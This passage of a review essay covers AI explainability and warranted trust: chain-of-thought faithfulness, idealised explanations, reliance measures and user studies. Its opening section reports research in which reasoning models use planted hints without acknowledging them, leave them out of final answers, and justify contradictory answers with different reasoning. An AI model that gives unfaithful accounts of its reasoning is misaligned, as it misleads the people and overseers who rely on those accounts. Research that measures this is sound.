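These rates depend on how they were measured, so they are not general rates of honesty. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A different automated procedure gave 82.6% on the same cases. Even when a model mentions the hint, the rest of its reasoning may not be faithful.

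Users often read only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, only 28.6% of final answers acknowledged the hint, compared with about 87.5% of chains of thought. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. But the models were instructed to choose an option, not to explain their choice, so some may have left out the hint because they gave a short answer.

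Problems also appear without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to opposite questions and justifying it with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. Someone who saw only one of the arguments could find it convincing. Models that write long chains of thought were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

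Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which parts of a chain of thought affected what followed. They took reasoning that two models had written for simple school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed substantially, they counted the removed sentence as influential. They then gave 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree 50 questions each, asking them to choose the influential sentence from four options.

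Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants could presumably follow the arithmetic, so they struggled to tell how the model had used the text.

The test was strict in an unusual way, because a reader could reasonably miss the correct choice and still know why the model got its final answer. In one example, the correct choice was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing it changed what the model wrote next.

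Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured effects on the final answer instead. They stopped a model at each step of its reasoning and had it finish the problem 50 times from there, recording how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step was the change this step made to that probability:

importance = probability after the step − probability before it

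In one geometry problem, the model's written reasoning included two checks for errors that looked equally important. The first made no difference, but the second found a mistake in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues had other language models read the reasoning and pick out the important steps. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but far worse than if they had known each step's measured effect. Training a model for the task helped considerably when the original answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. These results suggest that careful reading is not enough to identify which steps mattered, though the reasoning came from fairly small models solving maths problems, and results may differ for larger models and other tasks.

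Developers can train models to do better on faithfulness tests. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such training improves particular stand-ins for faithfulness, and the gains may not carry over to other tests. For example, one test may alter the written reasoning, while another makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether its answer changes. A model that has learned to mention planted hints might still give misleading reasons for a loan decision.

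### Whether a simplified explanation can be good enough

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong to some extent, because a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out that a full specification of a model and its training data would be complete but incomprehensible, so an explanation that people can understand has to leave things out. If explanations had to be completely true, no post hoc method would be acceptable to test in user studies.

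Some philosophers reply that this standard is too strict, because scientists also learn from models that are not strictly true. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, but it still helps people understand why heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. Philosophers call such a deliberate simplification an idealisation. *Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that an explanation can serve as an idealised representation of a black box "when things go well", and that its purpose is to help people understand why the system made a decision. By this standard, an explanation need not reproduce the black box's calculations or match every output.

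It is hard to tell when an idealisation is useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science does not require strict fidelity to the truth, but separates useful idealisations from deceptive ones. One example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. Like the ideal gas law, the model contained a falsehood, but the falsehood in the nitrogen model distorted the comparison between roads and farms.

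A similar comparison works for AI explanations. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the loan was too large and leaves out a dozen factors that barely affected the score. That explanation is incomplete but probably good enough for deciding whether to apply for a smaller loan. But someone deciding whether to deploy the bail model needs an explanation that includes race and gender. The language model's paragraph about the venture applicant got the reasons backwards, so it was not an idealisation.

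A simplified explanation can be adequate for one purpose and misleading for another. An applicant may only need to know what to change, while an auditor may need to know whether small factors add up to unfair treatment. A good comprehension score does not show that the explanation is adequate for either purpose.

Scientists can also check the ideal gas law against measurements, and know that it becomes inaccurate at high pressure. Users of an AI explanation rarely have this kind of information. A loan officer who knew that a system's explanations were unreliable for self-employed applicants could take extra care with those cases, but a clear, confident explanation does not show where it is unreliable.

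Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria for judging explanations when there is no ground truth:

- **Explanatory robustness:** different methods with the same goal give the same explanation for the same decision, and different explanations for different decisions.
- **Explanation method robustness:** a single method gives similar explanations for similar cases, and different explanations for clearly different cases.

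They write the first half of the second criterion as

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

where z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and X(z) is the explanation of a case. The functions d′ and d measure how different the cases and the explanations are, and ε and δ are limits chosen for the context. For example, two applicants with almost identical finances and risk scores should receive almost the same reasons. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the rule about different cases, since two quite different applicants may both have asked for too much money.

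Several popular methods fail these tests. In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed with each other. In another, most of the saliency maps tested looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings. A map that barely changes between the two is unlikely to describe what the trained network has learned.

Passing this test would be encouraging but not conclusive. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency alone does not ensure correctness, and that researchers still need to find out how closely robustness correlates with correctness. Two methods could consistently name an applicant's postcode when the model had used a closely related feature.

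Schuster and Boge also recommend relying less on human evaluation and testing the explanation methods themselves more rigorously. That makes sense for establishing whether an explanation is true, which participants usually can't judge. But human tests are still necessary, because most people who received fully correct explanations in Baer and colleagues' study could not describe what the AI was doing.

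The idealisation reply makes the lender's argument easier to defend by lowering the standard in its second step. The lender would have to show that its explanations were accurate enough for the decisions people would base on them, rather than completely true of the model, and would have to tell people where they were unreliable. It could test the explanations by changing the features named in a sample of them and seeing whether the model's scores moved as expected, and by checking whether SHAP and LIME agreed on the main reasons. Without these checks, the lender would not know whether participants with high comprehension scores had learned something true about the model or had remembered a false explanation of it.

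## When confidence in an AI system is warranted

People can understand a true explanation of a system and still have misplaced confidence in it, because the system itself may be bad. Accounts of warranted confidence differ mainly on whether people need to understand how a system reaches its outputs or only need good evidence that the outputs are right.

### Trust caused by trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines a contract as something people trust a system to do. A credit model's contract might be that its risk estimates are accurate, or that it doesn't discriminate by race. A person trusts the system on a contract if they believe it can meet the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy on that contract if it actually can meet it.

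Someone can therefore trust a system to fulfill one contract but not another. A loan officer might trust a model to rank salaried applicants accurately, but not to treat self-employed people fairly. Researchers can't distinguish these kinds of trust if their questionnaire only asks people whether they trust the system. Jacovi and colleagues want researchers to state the contract, and suggest that each of the EU expert group's seven requirements could be a source of useful contracts.

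A person's trust in an AI system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability to meet its contract could change that trust. For instance, companies with large budgets tend to produce both better models and more attractive interfaces. A user who trusts a model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model is good, because they would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. Distrust can also be warranted, and it is the right response to a system that can't meet its contract.

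Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust:

- **Intrinsic trust** comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand the true reasoning, and it has to match their idea of sound reasoning for the task.
- **Extrinsic trust** comes from the system's behaviour, such as its test results or its record in use. It can also come from the opinion of an expert who has examined the system.

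People trust doctors in both ways. They may trust one doctor for citing respected studies and another for a long history of correct diagnoses.

Someone who does not know what good reasoning on a task looks like cannot have intrinsic trust in a model, however simple the model is. That trust is also warranted only if the user's ideas about good reasoning are right. A loan officer who wrongly believes that all renters are bad risks would approve of a model that makes the same mistake.

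Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. The test cases have to be correctly labelled and representative, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and the measure has to fit the contract. For example, high overall accuracy doesn't show that a model is fair.

A user study can test whether people understand a system's reasoning, provided the explanation is faithful, and whether they understand the evidence about its performance. For example, it can test whether loan officers know that an accuracy figure came from another bank's customers. But researchers need a different study design to find out whether people's trust is warranted.

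### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

The causal definition implies an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Jacovi and colleagues propose that the size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted.

To learn what an explanation contributes, researchers also need a group that doesn't receive it. Suppose that such a study measured trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and got these invented results:

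| What participants received | Trust in the good system | Trust in the bad system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Explanation A | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Explanation B | 70 | 35 | 35 |

A study of the good system alone would favour explanation A, which raised trust by 20 points. But A raised trust in the bad system by the same amount, so it did nothing to help people tell the systems apart. The contribution of explanation B is

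(70 − 35) − (60 − 55) = 30 points

In their bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani did the reverse and changed only the explanation. The model's trustworthiness stayed the same, so it can't account for the large differences in the law students' trust.

The experiment is easy to get wrong. Suppose a radiologist trusts a diagnostic tool because of an independent audit, and researchers secretly make the tool worse without updating the audit report. The radiologist's trust will not change, but that wouldn't show that trusting audits is a mistake, because the researchers themselves made the report inaccurate. They would also have to change the report to match what a real audit of the worse tool would have found.

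Trust can also change in the right direction and still be too high. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of it. If a system's accuracy fell from 90% to 65% and the average trust rating fell only from 95 to 90, people would have noticed the change but reacted far too little.

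Participants also need to have something at stake. According to Jacovi and colleagues, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nobody depends on the model. They examined seven datasets commonly used to develop explanations for language systems. Only two or three involved tasks both laborious enough for people to need help and serious enough for mistakes to matter.

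Even good results in forward simulation don't show that trust is warranted, because participants may be predicting the outputs from some cue that is missing in other situations. Some contracts, such as protecting privacy, can't be checked by looking at individual outputs.

### Confidence without explanation

On the reliability view, people don't need to understand a system if they have good evidence that it works. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 with examples from medicine, where doctors often use treatments that trials have shown to be effective although nobody fully understands how they work. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to verify results can matter more than being able to explain them.

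Durán and Jongsma (2021) defended a version called computational reliabilism. As Ferrario and Loi recount, it holds that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable process produces them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, so nobody has to look inside it. Durán and Jongsma were not entirely consistent about transparency, writing both that more of it is not always necessary and that it is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi argue that only the first claim fits the rest of the view.

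The view is strongest when the evidence is extensive. Suppose a diagnostic tool gives the right answer for 9,500 of 10,000 scans. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

so the tool's accuracy on scans of the same kind is very probably between 94.6% and 95.4%. Reading explanations of a few outputs would add little to that estimate, and the explanations might be false. Mattioli and colleagues make a related point, that people can justify using a tool without being able to justify the tool itself.

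Research on trust has focused more on explanations than on reliability. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with AI ethics principles. They linked 108 of the papers to transparency and explainability, but only 23 to reliability and safety.

If the reliability view is right, a user study adds almost no evidence about the system considered apart from its users. It can still show how reliable doctors are when they use the system, and whether they know what the accuracy figure covers.

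### What a good record leaves open

A record of past cases may be a poor guide when conditions change. Suppose that 90% of the scans in the test came from a common type of scanner, on which the tool was 98% accurate, and 10% came from another type, on which it was only 68% accurate. Its overall accuracy was

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

A hospital that uses the two types equally would get

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68% = 83%

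The tool is the same in both calculations, and the uncertainty of less than half a percentage point gave no warning of the drop.

Defenders of the reliability view can reply that the hospital should test the tool on its own scans and keep checking. That is good advice, but the results may come late. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether borrowers repay, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A faithful explanation could reveal a problem earlier, such as a tool responding to a mark that one hospital prints on its scans.

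Good performance also doesn't settle whether the values behind a decision are acceptable. Two tools could both be 95% accurate even though one mostly misses cancers and the other mostly raises false alarms. Choosing between them requires judging which mistake is worse. Fairness involves similar choices because it has several formal measures and, as Jacovi and colleagues note, no system can satisfy all of them.

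*Justifiability and AI* uses a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which led to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in favour of it. An explanation might correctly show that an applicant's postcode led to the refusal of a loan. Even if the postcode predicts defaults well, someone would still have to argue that it is an acceptable ground for refusing the loan.

This objection supports openness about how a system works more strongly than it supports the explanations researchers usually test. SHAP scores for one scan don't show how the developer weighed missed cancers against false alarms. A user study could ask patients which balance they would accept. Their answers would be relevant, but majority approval wouldn't settle whether the balance was fair to the people who bear most of the errors.

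Cheon (2025) argues that explicability serves to enhance decision-makers' autonomy as well as to support warranted trust. Even when a tool is highly accurate, a doctor has to know why it suggested a diagnosis to be able to reason about that diagnosis rather than just accept or reject it.

### Trustworthiness before trust

Kästner and colleagues advise engineering for trustworthiness rather than trust, which changes what counts as a good explanation. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), they suggested that explanations sometimes fail to increase trust because they expose problems that users would otherwise miss. A developer who wants a trustworthy system has a reason to keep such an explanation and fix the problem, even if removing the explanation might increase trust.

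Kästner and colleagues accepted that trust matters, since a good system does little for people who refuse to use it. But they thought trustworthiness should come first, and that explanations could help achieve it. On this approach, a user study should measure how many faults people find by using an explanation and whether developers can correct them. Lower trust in a faulty version of the system would be a good result.

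Ferrario and Loi define trusting something as relying on it with little or no monitoring. They argue that an explanation fosters trust only if it gives people a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads them to monitor the system less.

They doubt that explanations do this for the people who use a system. A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether to accept a diagnosis is checking the system, which is the opposite of trusting it in this sense. Developers may use explanations to repair a model, but the justification for relying on the repaired model comes from testing it.

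Explanations can still help if people trust the AI system and its user as a pair. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heatmap then shows that the system relied on pixels far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a good reason to ignore it this time. Patients can trust the pair more because the dermatologist does not fully trust the system.

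A simple calculation shows what the explanation has to achieve. Let a be the AI system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and h the share of its correct outputs that the doctor wrongly rejects. Then

accuracy of the pair = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the system is 90% accurate and the doctor corrects 40% of its errors. If the doctor wrongly rejects 2% of its correct outputs, the pair is 92.2% accurate. If the doctor wrongly rejects 6% of them, the pair is only 88.6% accurate, which is worse than the system alone. The pair does better than the system only if

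c / h > a / (1 − a)

For a system with 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 9, so the doctor has to reject wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct ones. This becomes harder as the system's accuracy increases.

Ferrario and Loi make a philosophical argument and don't claim to have shown that doctors can find errors this well. A user study can measure c and h directly, with and without explanations, if it includes cases in which the AI is wrong. Measuring them may be a user study's most valuable contribution to the question of warranted trust, and it doesn't require a trust questionnaire.

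### Whether trust requires an explanation

Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI don't require explainability. Some other kinds probably do, but Baron considers them inappropriate for AI.

Baron explained the argument in an interview for the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). Reliance is being willing to use something, as people rely on a ladder. One moderate kind of trust adds an unquestioning attitude, so that the user doesn't keep asking whether the thing is fit for its purpose. In another moderate kind, the user gives a system authority to make certain decisions, as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. In Baron's view, a long record of good performance can justify moderate trust even if nobody could ever explain the system.

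Strong trust includes an expectation of goodwill or moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat, for example, may expect the friend to feel obliged to do it properly. To know whether this trust is appropriate, a person has to know something about the friend's reasons. But Baron thinks current AI systems have no goodwill or moral commitments, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this way, with or without an explanation.

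In one of Baron's examples, someone finds an alien device that recommends recipes and learns through use that its recommendations are consistently good. Relying on the device seems reasonable even though nobody knows how it works. A bad recipe does little harm, and the cook finds out at dinner. A radiologist, however, may not learn for months that a tool missed a cancer. The example therefore supports relying on an unexplained system when feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm, but leaves more doubt about other cases.

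Fan (2025) replied that explainability is necessary for AI to be trustworthy. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, reviewed the dispute and found Baron's case stronger than Fan allowed. Baron also accepts that explanations make AI easier to rely on, and that a society might be morally better off with decisions that people can understand, even if some efficiency is lost.

There is a further reason not to make explanation a condition of trust, which is that explaining can fail even when everyone is honest and willing. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* models an explainer who looks for an idea that the listener already understands and can build on. If the explainer has N ideas in total and shares K of them with the listener, and any idea can lead to any other, the expected number of further steps is

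N / (K + 1)

A search through 100 ideas takes 50 steps on average if one idea is shared, and 10 if nine are. A patient and an engineer may share so few ideas that giving up the search is rational, and the patient then has to decide whether to trust the system without an explanation. The paper calls trust an inferior substitute, because the patient can't apply or adapt knowledge they have only accepted. It also warns that a language model's easy but false explanations could lead people to stop asking for real ones.

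Some philosophers think trust is the wrong concept for machines. A ladder can be reliable or unreliable, but it can't be trustworthy because it can't betray anyone. Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so "trust" is a suitable word for their attitude. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating a system as though it had intentions can obscure its developers' responsibility.

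In a compromise called the duality of trust, people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) compares the competing concepts of trust by asking, among other things, whether they distinguish trust from reliance and make sense of distrust.

The disagreement matters for user studies because participants who agree with "I trust this system" could mean several things. They may expect accurate scores, or expect the lender to correct a mistake. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking about each expectation separately.

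### Trust through institutions

Most people can't check an AI system themselves, and many will never see an explanation of it, so they depend on others to check it. In the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than simply more trust, and that people place trust intelligently when they can ask questions and judge the answers. A loan applicant, for example, may be able to find out whether an independent body tested the lender's AI system and whether the lender deals with complaints.

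von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly concludes that the social and technical setting around an AI system should be worthy of trust, not just the system. Duenser and Douglas use the term procedural trust for trust that rests on rules and formal controls. It helps to explain why someone may use a product from a company they dislike, if they have confidence in the regulations the company has to follow.

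Ferrario and Loi cite O'Neill's warning that trying to rebuild public trust with ever tighter controls can damage it, because control expresses a lack of trust. Duenser and Douglas add that people may credit a company's good behaviour to the rules rather than to the company.

The institutions also have to be good at their job. The four ALTAI assessments that Tokas and colleagues compared differed so much on transparency that a certificate based on one of them could have been badly misleading.

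User studies can test whether people are able to use institutional evidence. Researchers could show some applicants a summary of a real audit, with its scope and the faults it found, and show others a badge that says only "certified trustworthy AI". Like a placebic explanation, the badge would give applicants no real information. If both groups trusted the system equally, the audit summary would not be helping applicants place their trust intelligently.

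### Two test cases

Consider an opaque diagnostic tool that was 95% accurate in large, independent tests, and another tool that comes with clear and faithful explanations but is wrong in 35% of cases. Participants in a comprehension test would do well with the explained tool and badly with the opaque one. Most of the accounts favour the opaque tool:

| Account | Opaque tool, 95% accurate | Explained tool, 65% accurate |
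|---|---|---|
| Contractual trust | Trust in its accuracy is warranted if the tests are the reason for it | Distrust of its accuracy is warranted |
| Reliability view | Confidence is justified for cases like those in the tests | Confidence is not justified |
| Trust as less monitoring | Doctors may check it less | Doctors should check every output |
| Institutional view | Depends on who ran the tests and who deals with errors | Depends on whether anyone acts on the error rate |

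The explained tool may still be useful. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no better than chance overall but is right more often for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets users trust the model on a narrower contract. For instance, if nearly all of the diagnostic tool's errors were in children, doctors could restrict its use to adults.

Doctors might also correct many of the errors. If they corrected 80% of them and wrongly rejected only 5% of the correct outputs, the formula above gives an accuracy of about 90% for the doctor and the tool together. But doctors who can do that may not need the tool, so a study should include a group of doctors who work without it.

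Radiologists don't need to know how the opaque tool works, but they do need to know which patients and scanners its tests covered, and what to do with a case that falls outside them. A user study of the tool should test whether they know this. A poor score would be a reason to train the radiologists or restrict the tool's use, even though the tool had passed its tests.

### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

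Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take the reliability view further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by a large group from universities and companies. They call on researchers to stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations of complex models. They do not object to models that people can read directly, or to developers using explanation tools to find bugs.

As part of their case, they cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. They argue that the methods have mainly helped developers, although the field's stated aim was to help users. They also describe a paradox, close to Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes: faithful explanations are too complicated for most users, and the ones users can follow leave out or misrepresent what the model does.

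Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify the system if it does well. Other researchers would continue to study how models work, but wouldn't present their findings to users as reasons for trust. Afroogh and colleagues compare this approach to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades because of clinical testing, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

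A simplified explanation can still be accurate enough for a particular purpose, so the paradox is less decisive than it seems. Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. People may be uncertain about what caused an opaque system's output, but conclusions drawn entirely by human scientists are uncertain too. Peters argues that explainable AI can still provide reasons that publicly justify an output.

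Ferrario and Loi's example of a dermatologist provides a better answer. A certificate might establish that a tool is right in 95 of every 100 cases, but the doctor still wouldn't know which five are wrong. If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of the picture, the doctor can sometimes spot the error. Certification also gives a refused applicant little basis for contesting a decision.

Some of the evidence that Afroogh and colleagues cite even suggests that developers should improve explanations rather than abandon them. Hoffman reviewed 34 explainable systems and found that interactive ones, which adapt to the user, best helped people make sense of the AI, but that developers rarely built them.

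The answer works only if explanations help people find errors. Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made errors harder to detect, and a certified tool would be better without explanations of that kind. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement about any particular tool by giving it to one group of doctors with explanations and to another without. The test would need to include enough wrong outputs to compare how many each group catches, and it should also compare how many correct outputs each group rejects.

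## Whether explanations help people trust the right answers

Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people accept an AI system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Most participants were lay people. The results are mixed, and many studies measured only how much people trusted a system, which gives little evidence of whether they trusted the right answers.

### Trust ratings

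Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies in a meta-analysis, which combines many results into one estimate. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They found 1,305 records and kept the studies that reported the statistics they needed. Sixty of the 90 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires.

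Atf and Lewis combined the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, but the scale they cite classes anything between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust.

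The studies also disagreed with one another more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie in the range

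0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or roughly 0.01 to 0.38

Explainability may therefore go with almost no extra trust in one setting and a fair amount in another.

Even a large correlation would not show that the trust was warranted, because an explanation can raise trust in both good and bad systems. An explanation can also help people without raising their average trust. Suppose a system is right half the time, and an explanation raises people's trust in its right answers by 10 points and lowers their trust in its wrong answers by 10 points. People get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their average trust stays the same, so a questionnaire about the system as a whole could fail to detect the improvement.

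Atf and Lewis distinguish between giving people all the relevant information so they can decide how much to trust a system and giving them selected information to make them trust it. Their analysis covers both kinds of trust, so we can't tell from the pooled correlation how much of the trust came from selective information. Like Kästner and colleagues, they recommend that designers prioritize trustworthiness over trust.

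Trust ratings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings on a scale of trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Ratings were higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

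### Measures of reliance

To find out whether people trust the right answers, researchers have to record what they do with right and wrong ones separately. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that did this. Two traditional measures are overreliance and underreliance:

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

These measures don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A loan officer who has already decided to refuse a sound borrower, and then sees the AI recommend the same, counts as overreliant even if they ignored the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that use only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right:

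relative AI reliance = changes to the right decision / cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right decisions kept / cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A perfect score on each is 100%. In the invented example below, loan officers decide on 100 applications before and after seeing an AI's advice. The last three columns give the number of correct final decisions.

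| Officer's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers give the following results:

| Measure | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
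|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 73% | 83% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 25% | 60% |

The persuasive explanation makes officers accept more good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects cancel out. It would therefore appear to have no effect in a study that measured only accuracy, and to be as good as the informative explanation in one that measured only relative AI reliance.

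The two relative measures can move in opposite directions in real experiments too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, and the one for the drop in self-reliance ran from 1% to 25%.

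Both relative measures require people to decide before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Deciding first is a known way to reduce overreliance, so people who see the AI's advice straight away, as many users do, may rely on it less carefully than participants in these studies.

### Early experiments and reviews

Early experiments showed how easily researchers could mistake explanations that persuade people for explanations that help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treated interpretability as something that researchers can't change or measure directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features in a model and whether people could see its workings, then separately measured whether people could simulate the model, how far they departed from its predictions and whether they noticed its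 mistakes.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* against judging explanations by ratings or by proxy tasks, which stand in for the real task. A common proxy task is predicting an AI's output. A loan officer may predict a model's recommendations well and still not know when to overrule them.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, questioned the evidence that explanations improve decisions, because earlier studies had found improvements only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. People can then improve just by following the AI more often, so the improvement doesn't show that they learned to judge its answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Across three datasets, people with AI help did better than either the people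 or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Explanations did not increase this benefit, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Complementary performance, where people working with AI do better than either alone, was unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better.

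Most of those experiments did not use generative AI. An update limited to generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers and reports similar results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples.

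The update also found that people improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. People may also have improved more because they followed a stronger AI more often, as Bansal and colleagues warned. The natural comparison is between people who have the AI's advice with an explanation and people who have only the advice. An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), made that comparison and found no significant difference in people's decisions.

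### An experiment with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the explanations that language models now give people. They recruited high school graduates through Prolific and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

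Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight problems, of which four answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

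- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw the answer and the model's full chain of thought.
- One saw the answer and a summary of the chain of thought, written by another model.
- One saw a one-sided explanation, for which the researchers had told another model to explain why the answer was correct.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

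Palod and colleagues also calculated a rate of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. After each problem, everyone who had seen more than the answer said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
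| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

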